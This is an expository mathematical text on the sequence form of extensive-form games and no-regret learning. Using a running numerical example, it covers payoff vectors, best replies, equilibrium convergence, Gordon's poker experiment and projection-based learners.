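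Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Best of Both Worlds*, prove the corresponding identity for games where a player can incur losses at every step, not only at the end. Each loss is assigned to the sequence the player has just completed.

The running example has no chance moves, so $c(z)=1$ at every leaf, but in Kuhn's poker the deal is a chance move. Suppose player 1 holds the Jack and player 2 the King. Player 1 checks (declines to bet), player 2 bets, and player 1 calls and loses 2 units. In *Foundations of extensive-form games*, Farina (2024) writes this leaf's contribution as −2 times the behaviour probabilities of the check, the bet and the call, leaving out the probability of the deal. With the deal's probability of 1/6 included, the contribution in terms of realisation plans is $-\tfrac{2}{6}\,x_{\text{call}}\,y_{\text{bet}}$, where $x_{\text{call}}$ already includes the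 probability of the earlier check.

### The payoff matrix

If player 2 also has perfect recall, then $p_2(z)$ is a coordinate of player 2's realisation plan *y*. The expected payoff becomes

$$x^\top A\,y=\sum_{\sigma,\tau}x_\sigma A_{\sigma\tau}\,y_\tau,$$

where the matrix *A* has a row for each of player 1's sequences and a column for each of player 2's. Each leaf belongs to the cell given by the two players' sequences on the path to it. This is the matrix for the running example, with blanks for zeros:

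| | ∅ | a | b | c | d | ap | aq | cs | ct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **∅** | | | | | 5 | | | | |
| **L** | | 5 | | | | | | | |
| **R** | | | | | | | | | |
| **C** | | | 10 | | | | | 20 | 50 |
| **D** | | | 20 | | | | | 30 | 15 |
| **RU** | | | | | | 10 | 20 | | |
| **RV** | | | | | | 15 | −5 | | |

Von Stengel gives the same matrix but labels the last two columns bs and bt, evidently a slip, since s and t follow c.

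Kroer describes each filled cell as holding the payoff at its leaf. In a game with chance moves, several leaves can share a cell, and the entry is the sum of their payoffs, each multiplied by its chance probability $c(z)$. Suppose that after d a fair coin decides whether player 1 receives 0 or 10. Both leaves belong to the cell for ∅ and d, whose entry is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.

The number of non-zero entries cannot exceed the number of leaves. Here 12 of the 63 cells are non-zero. A table of reduced pure plans would have only 36 cells, but each would contain a payoff. The advantage of the sequence form is already clear in Kuhn's poker, where each player has 13 sequences. The sequence-form matrix has 169 cells, 30 of them non-zero, whereas a table of reduced pure plans would have 27 × 64 = 1,728 cells.

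### Linear in each plan, but not in all of them together

The payoff $x^\top Ay$ is linear in *x* when *y* is fixed, and linear in *y* when *x* is fixed. It is not linear in the pair (*x*, *y*), because each term is a product of one weight from each player. In the coin example, the plans (R, U) and (a, q) give a payoff of 20, and the plans (R, V) and (a, p) give 15. If both players move to the midpoint of their two plans, the payoff is 10, although the average of the two payoffs is 17.5. If only one player moves to the midpoint, the payoff is the average. Against (a, q), player 1 earns 20 with (R, U), −5 with (R, V), and 7.5 with their midpoint.

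A learner who chooses only *x* therefore faces a linear function in every round, although the function's coefficients change whenever player 2 changes strategy. Choosing both plans at once would be a harder, non-linear problem.

With *n* players, each leaf contributes a product of *n* weights. If $x_{i,\sigma}$ is the weight that player *i* puts on sequence σ, and $\sigma_i(z)$ is player *i*'s sequence on the path to *z*, then player *k*'s expected payoff is

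$$\sum_z u_k(z)\,c(z)\prod_{i=1}^{n}x_{i,\sigma_i(z)}.$$

A function like this is multilinear, meaning it is linear in each player's plan when the other plans are fixed. Suppose a third player, with plan *w*, took over the choice between p and q in the running example. The term $10\,x_{RU}\,y_{ap}$ would become $10\,x_{RU}\,y_a\,w_p$. If player 2 chose a with probability 0.4 and player 3 chose p with probability 0.5, the coefficient of $x_{RU}$ in this term would be 10 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 2, the same as if player 2 had made both choices with those probabilities.

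Player 1 can therefore treat everyone else as one opponent. *On the Optimality of Dilated Entropy and Lower Bounds for Online Learning* (Fan, Kroer and Farina, 2024) also combines the other players with chance in a single vector of reach probabilities. Player 1's payoff stays linear even if the other players coordinate secretly, as long as their choices are independent of player 1's. The probabilities of their joint moves may then no longer be products of individual weights.

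### Computing the payoff vector

A computer can find the payoff vector in one pass over the tree, without listing any plans. It starts with a vector of zeros and walks down from the root, tracking player 1's current sequence and the product of the other players' and chance's probabilities so far. At each leaf, it multiplies this product by player 1's payoff and adds the result to the coordinate for player 1's sequence. The pass visits each node once, so the work is proportional to the size of the tree.

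Suppose player 2 opens with a, b, c or d with probabilities 0.4, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, chooses p or q with probability 0.5 each, and chooses s or t with probability 0.5 each. Player 2's realisation plan is then

| Sequence | ∅ | a | b | c | d | ap | aq | cs | ct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

After a, the product is 0.4, so the leaf at L adds 5 × 0.4 = 2 to the coordinate for L. After R, player 2's choice between p and q reduces the product to 0.2. The two leaves at U therefore add 10 × 0.2 = 2 and 20 × 0.2 = 4 to the coordinate for RU, and the other leaves contribute to their coordinates in the same way.

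| Player 1's sequence | Contributions from leaves | Coordinate of *g* |
|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 5 × 0.1 | 0.5 |
| L | 5 × 0.4 | 2 |
| R | none | 0 |
| C | 10 × 0.2 + 20 × 0.15 + 50 × 0.15 | 12.5 |
| D | 20 × 0.2 + 30 × 0.15 + 15 × 0.15 | 10.75 |
| RU | 10 × 0.2 + 20 × 0.2 | 6 |
| RV | 15 × 0.2 − 5 × 0.2 | 2 |

The result is $Ay$, the matrix times player 2's plan. Computing it requires player 2's probabilities everywhere, including at nodes that play did not reach, so a player who sees only the moves made cannot compute it.

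Each coordinate of *g* multiplies player 1's average payoff by the probability that the others make that payoff possible. If player 1 plays R and then U whenever possible, player 2 allows this with probability 0.4, and player 1 then earns 15 on average, so the coordinate for RU is 0.4 × 15 = 6. Player 2 opens with b or c with probability 0.5, and player 1 then earns 25 on average by playing C, so the coordinate for C is 0.5 × 25 = 12.5.

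The coordinate for R is 0 because no leaf comes directly after R. R can still be worth playing, because the payoffs that follow it are counted under RU and RV. The coordinate for the empty sequence is 0.5 and comes from the opening d, which gives player 1 a payoff of 5 before player 1 can move.

For the worked plan from the previous section, multiplying each coordinate of *g* by the corresponding weight gives an expected payoff of

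$$0.5(1)+2(0.5)+0(0.5)+12.5(0.3)+10.75(0.7)+6(0.2)+2(0.3)=14.575.$$

Summing directly over the twelve leaves gives the same figure. The probability of each leaf is player 1's weight times player 2's weight.

| Leaf | Probability | Payoff | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, L | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | 5 | 1 |
| a, R, p, U | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 10 | 0.4 |
| a, R, p, V | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 15 | 0.9 |
| a, R, q, U | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 20 | 0.8 |
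| a, R, q, V | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | −5 | −0.3 |
| b, C | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 10 | 0.6 |
| b, D | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | 20 | 2.8 |
| c, C, s | 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045 | 20 | 0.9 |
| c, C, t | 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045 | 50 | 2.25 |
| c, D, s | 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.105 | 30 | 3.15 |
| c, D, t | 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.105 | 15 | 1.575 |
| d | 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 |
| **Total** | **1** | | **14.575** |

### Why the payoff vector is not unique

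Different payoff vectors can define the same expected payoff function on realisation plans. Suppose player 1 must pay a fee of 1 for playing R. If player 1 pays immediately, the coordinate for R changes from 0 to −0.4, because player 2 allows R with probability 0.4. If player 1 pays at the end of the game, the fee lowers the payoffs at the four leaves after R, so the coordinates for RU and RV each fall by 0.4 and the coordinate for R stays at 0. The timing does not affect the expected payoff, because $x_{RU}+x_{RV}=x_R$ in every realisation plan.

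The same reasoning applies to every consistency equation. Take any vector *v* with one entry for each equation in $Ex=e$, and add $E^\top v$ to the payoff vector. For every realisation plan,

$$\langle g+E^\top v,\,x\rangle=\langle g,x\rangle+\langle v,Ex\rangle=\langle g,x\rangle+\langle v,e\rangle=\langle g,x\rangle+v_\varnothing,$$

where $v_\varnothing$ is the entry of *v* for the equation $x_\varnothing=1$. Every plan's payoff changes by the same constant, so the ranking of the plans stays the same, and so does regret. If $v_\varnothing=0$, the payoffs do not change at all.

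Adding a vector *h* to the payoff vector changes every plan's payoff by the same constant only if *h* is a combination of the rows of *E*. From a plan whose weights are all positive, such as the worked plan, a small enough step in any direction *r* with $Er=0$ leads to another realisation plan. If *h* changes both plans' payoffs equally, then $\langle h,r\rangle=0$. Since this holds for every such *r*, *h* is orthogonal to the null space of *E* and is therefore a combination of its rows.

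This freedom lets authors choose different conventions. Fan and colleagues attach rewards only to sequences after which the player has no more decisions. In the running example, that means removing the 0.5 from the empty sequence and adding it to each of the coordinates for C and D, which become 13 and 11.25. Every plan still earns the same because $x_C+x_D=x_\varnothing$. But the vector's entries change, so anyone stating a bound that depends on their size has to specify the convention.

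### Finding a best reply from the bottom up

A best reply is a plan that maximises $\langle g,x\rangle$ over the polytope. Listing the corners could take exponentially long, but one pass through player 1's information sets is enough. The pass starts with the information sets that have no later ones below them. For each information set *I*, it computes the value

$$V(I)=\max_{m\text{ at }I}\Big(g_m+\sum_{J:\ \mathrm{par}(J)=m}V(J)\Big).$$

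The sum covers the information sets that player 1 might reach next after move *m*. Each counts in full because the other players and chance determine which one arises, and *g* already includes their probabilities.

In the running example, the pass has three steps:

1. At {U, V}, the coordinates are 6 for U and 2 for V. Player 1 chooses U, and the value is 6.
2. At {L, R}, L is worth 2, and R is worth 0 + 6 = 6. Player 1 chooses R, and the value is 6.
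3. At {C, D}, C is worth 12.5 and D is worth 10.75. Player 1 chooses C, and the value is 12.5.

The sets {L, R} and {C, D} both follow the empty sequence, so the best payoff is 0.5 + 6 + 12.5 = 19. The best reply is (R, U, C).

At {C, D}, player 1 would prefer D after b (20 instead of 10) but C after c (35 on average instead of 22.5). Player 1 cannot tell the two situations apart, so the coordinates of *g* for C and D add the contributions from both. If player 2 never opened with a, the coordinates for L, RU and RV would all be 0, and any choices at {L, R} and {U, V} would be part of a best reply.

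The method works because no plan can earn more than $x_{\mathrm{par}(I)}V(I)$ from an information set *I* and everything below it, and some plan earns exactly that. If there is nothing below *I*, the bound holds because the weights at *I* add up to $x_{\mathrm{par}(I)}$ and no move there has a coordinate above $V(I)$. Otherwise, suppose the bound holds for all the sets below *I*. Each move *m* then contributes at most $x_m$ times the expression in brackets, which is at most $x_mV(I)$, and adding over the moves gives the bound for *I*. Choosing a maximising move at every information set turns all these inequalities into equalities. If the pass instead averages over the moves at each set, using the player's current probabilities, it gives the counterfactual values that another family of learners uses.

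The values also provide a proof that no plan can earn more than 19. Von Stengel states the best-reply problem as a linear program, which maximises $\langle g,x\rangle$ subject to $Ex=e$ and $x\ge 0$, and pairs it with a dual program:

$$\text{minimise } \langle e,v\rangle\quad\text{subject to}\quad E^\top v\ge g.$$

The dual has one variable for each consistency equation. The total of 19 and the values 6, 12.5 and 6 for {L, R}, {C, D} and {U, V} satisfy all its constraints, and the objective $\langle e,v\rangle$ is 19. Every realisation plan $x$ has nonnegative weights, so $\langle g,x\rangle\le\langle E^\top v,x\rangle=\langle v,e\rangle=19$.

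The differences $E^\top v-g$ show what each suboptimal move costs. They are 4 for L, 1.75 for D, 4 for RV, and 0 for the other four sequences. The worked plan puts weights 0.5, 0.7 and 0.3 on L, D and RV, so it falls short of the best reply by

$$4(0.5)+1.75(0.7)+4(0.3)=4.425,$$

which is exactly 19 − 14.575. A plan is a best reply if and only if it puts zero weight on every sequence with a positive cost.

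The same matrix gives player 2's best reply. If player 1 uses the worked plan, the coefficients of player 2's weights, $A^\top x$, are 2.5 for a, 17 for b, 5 for d, 6.5 for ap, 2.5 for aq, 27 for cs, 25.5 for ct, and 0 for ∅ and c. These are still payoffs to player 1, and the game is zero-sum, so player 2 takes the minimum at each information set. Player 1 gets 2.5 + 2.5 = 5 if player 2 opens with a and follows with q, and also gets 5 if player 2 opens with d. Opening with b gives player 1 17, and opening with c gives at least 25.5, so player 2's best reply to the worked plan holds player 1 to 5.

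## From regret in the game to online linear optimisation

Player 1 can learn the game with any online linear optimisation method that works on the sequence-form polytope, because the method's regret on the polytope exactly equals player 1's regret in the game, whatever the opponents do.

### The reduction

Let $\mathcal X$ be player 1's sequence-form polytope. In round *t* the learner picks a plan $x^t$ in $\mathcal X$, and player 1 uses the behaviour strategy $\sigma^t$ that division recovers from it. The other players use $\tau^t$, which fixes a payoff vector $g^t$. Then, for every number of rounds *T*,

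$$\max_{\sigma}\sum_{t=1}^{T}u(\sigma,\tau^t)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}u(\sigma^t,\tau^t)=\max_{x\in\mathcal X}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\langle g^t,x\rangle-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\langle g^t,x^t\rangle.$$

The proof only combines earlier results. Since $\sigma^t$ has the plan $x^t$, linearity gives $u(\sigma^t,\tau^t)=\langle g^t,x^t\rangle$ in every round, so the totals subtracted in the two regrets are equal. A fixed strategy $\sigma$ has the same plan $x$ in every round, so its total payoff is $\sum_t\langle g^t,x\rangle$. Every strategy has a plan in $\mathcal X$, and every point of $\mathcal X$ is the plan of some strategy, so the two maxima range over the same set of totals and are equal.

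Because this is an equation, a regret bound for the linear problem carries over to the game with the same constants. Farina (2024), in *Learning in extensive-form games*, concludes that all the standard results on external regret apply to sequential games through the sequence form.

We can check the equation on the four rounds from the first section, in which player 1 earned 40 and the best fixed plan would have earned 80.

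| Round | Player 2 | ∅ | L | R | C | D | RU | RV | Player 1 earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, p | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| 2 | a, q | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | −5 | −5 |
| 3 | b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 4 | c, s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| **Sum** | | 0 | 10 | 0 | 30 | 50 | 30 | 10 | 40 |

The best fixed plan is a best reply to the last row, and we can find it by working from the bottom up, without listing the six plans. U beats V by 30 to 10, R then beats L by 30 to 10, and D beats C by 50 to 30. The plan (R, U, D) earns 30 + 50 = 80, so the regret is 40, as before.

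The linear problem is harder than the game in one respect, because a general-purpose learner must handle any bounded payoff vector, whereas player 2 can only produce vectors of the form $Ay$. For example, no strategy of player 2 gives a vector with 5 on L and 20 on D, because player 2 would have to open with both a and b with probability 1. A learner designed around the matrix $A$ might therefore do better than the general bounds.

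### One round, step by step

Each round of the repeated game runs as follows:

1. The learner computes a plan $x^t$ from the payoff vectors of earlier rounds.
2. Player 1 turns the plan into move probabilities by dividing each weight by its parent's weight. This takes time proportional to the number of sequences, as *Online Convex Optimization for Sequential Decision Processes and Extensive-Form Games* (2018) points out.
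3. The other players choose their strategies for the round.
4. Everyone plays the game, and player 1's expected payoff is $\langle g^t,x^t\rangle$.
5. One pass over the tree turns the other players' strategies into the payoff vector $g^t$.
6. The learner receives $g^t$ and updates its records.

Regret here is measured in expected payoffs, but actual payoffs also depend on luck. In the running example, a single payoff lies between −5 and 50, so its standard deviation is at most 27.5. Over *T* rounds, the standard deviation of the gap between player 1's total payoff and its expected value is at most $27.5\sqrt T$, so the average gap per round tends towards zero as *T* grows.

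### What the learner needs

The learner must always output a feasible plan, and simple update rules do not guarantee this. Suppose player 1 starts from the worked plan, with weights 0.5 on L and R, 0.2 on RU and 0.3 on RV, and meets a and p. A natural update adds the payoff vector times a small step size, say 0.01. This raises the weights of L, RU and RV to 0.55, 0.3 and 0.45, and leaves R at 0.5. The weights at {L, R} then sum to 1.05 instead of 1, and those at {U, V} sum to 0.75 instead of 0.5, the weight of R, so the result is not a plan.

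One remedy is to move to the nearest point of the polytope, which is called projection. Here the nearest plan has weights 0.47 on L, 0.53 on R, 0.19 on RU and 0.34 on RV, with C and D unchanged. It earns 9.35 against a and p, compared with 9 for the worked plan. The weight on L falls despite its positive payoff because R leads to higher payoffs. In larger games the projection involves every information set at once. Waugh and Bagnell (2014), in *A Unified View of Large-scale Zero-sum Equilibrium Computation*, call it complicated and computationally demanding. Other learners avoid it by solving a different problem over the polytope, such as finding a best reply or maximising the payoff minus a penalty.

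The learner must also receive the whole payoff vector. This is easy when a computer plays both sides to solve a game, since it has both plans in memory. As Müller and colleagues observe, it is much less realistic against a real opponent, because player 1 sees only one path through the tree. To learn from the played outcome alone, player 1 must estimate the missing coordinates.

The learner needs only player 1's consistency equations and a payoff vector after each round, so it can run without the other players' payoffs, the number of players or the payoff matrix. Many learners also use a bound on the size of the payoff vectors to set their step sizes.

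### Opponents who react

A regret bound for online linear optimisation holds for every bounded sequence of payoff vectors, so it holds even if opponents adapt to everything player 1 has done so far. Gordon (2005) makes the same point in *No-regret algorithms for structured prediction problems*, noting that the losses in different rounds may depend on each other, for example because of an outside agent's actions.

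The first section showed that a player who picks pure strategies deterministically can suffer regret proportional to *T*. A learner on the polytope can be deterministic and still avoid this, even if opponents predict its plan, because the plan contains probabilities and only the random draws within the round have to stay hidden. For example, an opponent who knows the algorithm can compute that player 1 will play U with probability 0.4, but cannot tell whether U will come up this time.

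The meaning of low regret is less clear against such opponents, because regret holds their moves fixed even though they might have reacted to a different plan. In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) therefore propose policy regret, a stronger notion that accounts for those reactions.

Even against adaptive opponents, though, low regret guarantees a minimum payoff. Let *v* be the largest expected payoff per round that player 1 can secure against every opponent with a fixed plan. That plan earns at least *vT* in total, and the best fixed plan earns at least as much, so player 1 earns at least $vT-R^T$. In the running example *v* is 5, because player 1 can secure 5 by always playing L, since b and c lead to at least 10, and player 2 can hold player 1 to 5 by opening with d. Gordon notes that a no-regret learner achieves this minimum in the long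 run without knowing the payoffs in advance.

### Two learners approach a Nash equilibrium

Suppose the game is zero-sum and both players use no-regret learners. Player 1 receives the payoff vector $Ay^t$, and player 2 receives $-A^\top x^t$. A pair of plans is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by switching to another plan, and an ε-Nash equilibrium if neither can gain more than ε.

Let $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ be the averages of the two players' plans over *T* rounds, and let *w* be player 1's average payoff per round. Since payoffs are linear in each plan, the players' average regrets are

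$$\frac{R_1^T}{T}=\max_x x^\top A\bar y-w,\qquad \frac{R_2^T}{T}=w-\min_y \bar x^\top Ay.$$

Adding them cancels *w*:

$$\frac{R_1^T+R_2^T}{T}=\max_x x^\top A\bar y-\min_y \bar x^\top Ay.$$

The right-hand side is the sum of what each player can gain by switching to a best reply when the players use $\bar x$ and $\bar y$. Player 1 can gain $\max_x x^\top A\bar y-\bar x^\top A\bar y$, and player 2 can gain $\bar x^\top A\bar y-\min_y\bar x^\top Ay$. Neither gain is negative, so each is at most the sum of the average regrets. If both average regrets are below ε, the average plans are a 2ε-Nash equilibrium, which is how Waugh and Bagnell state the theorem. With regret bounds proportional to $\sqrt T$, halving the guaranteed error takes four times as many rounds.

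The four rounds above illustrate the equation, although neither player used a good learner. Player 1's average plan has weights 0.25 on L, 0.75 on R, 0.75 on C, 0.25 on D, 0.5 on RU and 0.25 on RV. Player 2's average plan has weights 0.5 on a and 0.25 on each of b, c, ap, aq and cs. Player 1's average regret was 10. Player 2 lost 10 per round but could have lost 5 by always opening with d, so Player 2's average regret was 5.

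If both players use their average plans, player 1 earns 13.75. Player 1 could raise this to 20 with a best reply, a gain of 6.25, and player 2 could lower it to 5, a gain of 8.75. The gains add up to 15, which is also the sum of the two average regrets. This sum measures how far the plans are from an equilibrium, and here it is still large.

The same equation proves von Neumann's minimax theorem for these games. The amount player 1 can guarantee is at most the amount to which player 2 can limit player 1, and the two differ by at most the right-hand side. No-regret learners make the right-hand side arbitrarily small, so the two amounts are equal. This common amount is the value of the game.

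### Averaging plans, not move probabilities

The equilibrium proof depends on averaging realisation plans. Averaging the move probabilities instead can give a different strategy, as an earlier example showed, and the theorem does not cover that strategy.

Suppose player 1 uses two strategies equally often. One always plays R and then U. The other plays R with probability 0.1, and then V.

| | Weight of R | Weight of RU | Weight of RV | Probability of U after R |
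|---|---|---|---|---|
| R, then U | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| R with probability 0.1, then V | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Average of the plans | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.909 |
| Average of the move probabilities | 0.55 | 0.275 | 0.275 | 0.5 |

In the average plan, U follows R with probability 0.5/0.55, or about 0.909. This matches the frequency an observer would see over many rounds, since the strategy that plays V after R rarely plays R. Averaging the move probabilities gives 0.5 instead.

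The difference affects payoffs. Against a and q, the two strategies earn 20 and 4, an average of 12. The average plan also earns 12, but the strategy with averaged move probabilities earns 6.375. Against a and p, that strategy earns 9.125 while the original two average 8, so averaging move probabilities can make the payoff too high or too low.

Move probabilities can still be averaged if each round counts in proportion to the player's own probability of reaching the information set. For a move *m* at information set *I*, the correct average is

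$$\bar X_m=\frac{\sum_t x^t_{\mathrm{par}(I)}\,X^t_m}{\sum_t x^t_{\mathrm{par}(I)}}.$$

*Solving Large Extensive-Form Games with Strategy Constraints* (2018) defines the average strategy this way. A program can keep a running total of the weight on each sequence and convert the totals to probabilities at the end.

### Gordon's experiment with one-card poker

Gordon wrote in 2005 that he knew of no earlier use of online learning to play extensive-form games. His family of algorithms, Lagrangian Hedging, keeps a regret vector with one coordinate for each sequence. In terms of payoffs, it is

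$$s^T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(g^t-\langle g^t,x^t\rangle\,e_\varnothing\big),$$

where $e_\varnothing$ has a 1 for the empty sequence and zeros elsewhere. Every plan puts weight 1 on the empty sequence, so $\langle s^T,x\rangle$ is the regret for not having played *x* throughout. For the four rounds above, the regret vector is the sum row of the payoff table with −40 in place of 0 for the empty sequence. Its product with the plan (R, U, D) is −40 + 30 + 50 = 40.

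To choose the next plan, the version in Gordon's experiment finds the non-negative multiple of a plan closest to $s^T$ and rescales it to a plan. If we switched to this version after these four rounds, that multiple would be 10 times the plan (R, U, D), so it would play (R, U, D) in round five.

Gordon tested the algorithm on one-card poker, a larger version of Kuhn's game. The gambler and the dealer each put in \$1 and receive one card from a 13-card deck. The gambler bets \$0 or \$1, and then the dealer does the same. If the gambler bet nothing and the dealer bet \$1, the gambler may match the bet. A player who does not match a bet folds and loses the initial \$1. If neither player folds, the higher card wins.

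Each player has 52 moves, and therefore 53 sequences. Without the sequence form, a learner would have to choose among 3¹³ (about 1.6 million) reduced pure plans for the gambler and 4¹³ (about 67 million) for the dealer. Gordon assumed that the learner sees the full payoff vector after each hand, but a player in ordinary poker does not.

The value of the game is −\$0.064, so with optimal play the gambler loses 6.4 cents per hand on average. Gordon's *No-regret Algorithms for Online Convex Programs* (2006) shows two typical runs of about 250 hands. After every fifth hand, Gordon averaged the learner's plans so far and computed how the average plan would do against an opponent who knew it and played a best reply.

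When both players used the algorithm, their average plans converged to minimax strategies, which secure the value of the game. The curves oscillated on the way. As one player learned to exploit a weakness in the other, it created a new weakness in its own play, which the other then exploited. Each weakness was smaller than the last.

Against a gambler who never changed strategy, the dealer quickly learned to win. The dealer's average plan did not approach a minimax strategy, and there was no reason to expect it to, because regret minimisation is meant to produce good results against the opponent's actual play. Here that meant exploiting a weak gambler.

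The experiment is small, and Gordon's bound does not explain how fast the players learned. The bound is $d\sqrt{Td}$, where *d* is the number of sequence weights and *T* is the number of hands. For *d* = 52 and *T* = 250, it is about 5,900, but regret after 250 hands cannot exceed 250 if payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The bound does show that average regret eventually vanishes.

### Exploiting opponents without much risk

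The dealer's success raises the question of what a player risks by trying to exploit an opponent. A minimax plan always secures the value of the game but may not exploit the opponent's mistakes. A no-regret learner does exploit them, but it may fall short of the value by a total proportional to $\sqrt T$ over $T$ rounds.

Müller and colleagues combine the advantages of both. Their goal in online linear optimisation is regret of at most a constant relative to a chosen safe point, and of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, relative to the best point in hindsight. They then use the reduction to extend a solution to sequential games, with a minimax plan as the safe point. Their theorems cover players who see only the outcome of their play. For players who see the whole payoff vector, they credit earlier work, especially the Phased Aggression algorithm of Even-Dar and colleagues, but they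 know of no previous work that applied it to games.

With full payoff vectors, the method is simple enough to prove here. Let $x^c$ be the safe plan, and take any learner on the polytope whose regret is at most *R* over any stretch of up to *T* rounds. Player 1 plays the mixture

$$x^t=\alpha\,\hat x^t+(1-\alpha)\,x^c,$$

where $\hat x^t$ is the learner's plan. The mixture is also a plan, because the polytope is convex. At first α is 1/*R*, so player 1 stays close to the safe plan. Whenever some fixed plan has beaten the safe plan by more than 2*R* since the last restart, player 1 doubles α, up to a maximum of 1, and restarts the learner. Once α reaches 1, player 1 simply follows the learner.

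In a phase between two restarts, the learner falls short of the safe plan by at most *R*, so the mixture falls short by at most α*R*. If the phase ends in a restart, some plan has beaten the safe plan by more than 2*R*. The learner trails that plan by at most *R*, so the learner has beaten the safe plan by more than *R* and the mixture has beaten it by more than α*R*.

In successive phases α*R* is 1, 2, 4 and so on. The completed phases have therefore gained at least 1 + 2 + 4 + … relative to the safe plan, and the current phase can lose at most one more than that sum, so Player 1's total regret relative to the safe plan is never more than 1.

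In each phase, regret relative to the best fixed plan is at most about 2*R* plus the payoff range of a single round. There are about log₂ *R* phases, so the total is of order *R* log *R*. If *R* is proportional to $\sqrt T$, the total exceeds $\sqrt T$ by only a logarithmic factor.

In the running example, the worked plan can serve as the safe plan because it earns at least 5 against any opponent. Player 1 is then guaranteed an expected total of at least 5*T* − 1. If player 2 kept repeating the four rounds in the table, the worked plan would earn 14.5 per round and the best fixed plan would earn 20. Player 1's average would approach 20.

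### More than two players

With three or more players, or with two whose interests are not directly opposed, each player can still run a no-regret learner, because the reduction requires only that a player's payoff be linear in their own plan. But the proof that average plans approach a Nash equilibrium no longer works, because the players' payoffs do not cancel when we add their regrets.

The players instead approach a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is a probability distribution over joint strategies. A mediator draws a joint strategy from this distribution and tells each player their part. No player can gain on average by committing to a fixed strategy before hearing the draw. In an ε-coarse correlated equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε on average by doing so.

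To build an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium from repeated play, let the mediator pick one of the *T* rounds uniformly at random and have everyone use their plan from that round. Player *i*'s expected payoff is then their average payoff over the *T* rounds. A player who instead commits to a fixed plan *x* expects the average payoff *x* would have earned against the others' plans. By the definition of regret, the gain from committing is at most $R_i^T/T$. The mediator's distribution over joint plans is therefore an ε-coarse correlated equilibrium, with ε equal to the largest average regret (or zero if no player's regret is positive).

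The average must be taken over the players' joint play, because multiplying their separate averages gives a different distribution, which need not be an equilibrium of either kind. Celli, Marchesi and colleagues (2019) show this in *Learning to Correlate in Multi-Player General-Sum Sequential Games* with a two-player simultaneous-move game. The entries give the row player's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
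|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Right** | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

Suppose both players alternate between left and right, always matching each other. Each always earns 1, the highest payoff in the game, so neither has any regret. The average of joint play puts probability 1/2 on both playing left and 1/2 on both playing right, and is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Each player's own average is an even mixture of left and right. If they play these mixtures independently, every cell has probability 1/4 and each player earns only 3/4, although either could earn 1 by switching alone to always playing left.

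*Approximating Nash Equilibria in General-Sum Games via Meta-Learning* (2025) shows that the players' separate averages are close to a Nash equilibrium when a coarse correlated equilibrium is close to the product of those averages, meaning that the players' choices are close to independent.

In a two-player zero-sum game, a program therefore needs to store only one running average per player. In other games it must record which plans the players used together, for example by storing every round's plans. It does not need to store distributions over pure strategies, because behaviour strategies suffice for coarse correlated equilibria, as *The complexity of approximate (coarse) correlated equilibrium for incomplete information games* (2024) notes. Celli and colleagues also describe a method that draws a pure plan for each player in every round and counts how often each combination occurs.

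A game can have many coarse correlated equilibria, and some give the players much higher payoffs than others. No-regret learning leads towards the set of these equilibria, but not necessarily towards a good one. Celli and colleagues prove that, in games with at least three players, counting chance as a player, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee finding an equilibrium whose total payoff is within any polynomial factor of the best unless P = NP.

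## Learners that work on the whole polytope

A learner on the sequence-form polytope must turn the payoff vectors it has received into a new plan that is non-negative and consistent. The standard methods differ mainly in how they do this and how much computation it takes.

Let $G^t=g^1+\dots+g^t$ be the sum of the payoff vectors so far, and let η > 0 be the step size, which controls how strongly the learner reacts to payoffs. Unless stated otherwise, the examples use η = 0.1 and the payoff vector computed earlier for a player 2 who randomises over all four openings:

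| Sequence | ∅ | L | R | C | D | RU | RV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *g* | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 12.5 | 10.75 | 6 | 2 |

Against this vector the worked plan earns 14.575, and the best reply, (R, U, C), earns 19.

### Projected gradient ascent

The simplest learner takes a step along the latest payoff vector and then projects the result onto the polytope, as in the earlier example:

$$x^{t+1}=\arg\min_{x\in\mathcal X}\ \big\|x-(x^t+\eta g^t)\big\|^2 .$$

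The output is non-negative and consistent because the minimum ranges only over plans. The difficulty lies in finding the minimum.

From the worked plan, the raw step gives 0.7 for L, 0.5 for R, 1.55 for C, 1.775 for D, 0.8 for RU and 0.5 for RV. The weights of C and D must sum to 1 and share no constraint with the other weights, so we can project them separately. Subtracting 1.1625 from each gives 0.3875 and 0.6125. The other four weights depend on one another, because raising the weight of R also raises the total weight of RU and RV.

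Farina gives an exact projection algorithm that extends an idea of Gilpin's and works from the bottom of the tree. For each information set *I*, consider half the smallest squared distance achievable at *I* and below when the parent sequence has weight *s*. The algorithm stores the derivative of this quantity, $\lambda_I(s)$, which is always an increasing function made of straight pieces. In the example,

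$$\lambda_{\{U,V\}}(s)=\begin{cases}s-0.8 & \text{if } s\le 0.3,\\ (s-1.3)/2 & \text{if } s\ge 0.3.\end{cases}$$

Up to a parent weight of 0.3, all of it goes to RU. Above 0.3, RU and RV share each further increase equally. At {L, R}, the projection balances the marginal costs of the two moves:

$$x_L-0.7=(x_R-0.5)+\lambda_{\{U,V\}}(x_R),\qquad x_L+x_R=1.$$

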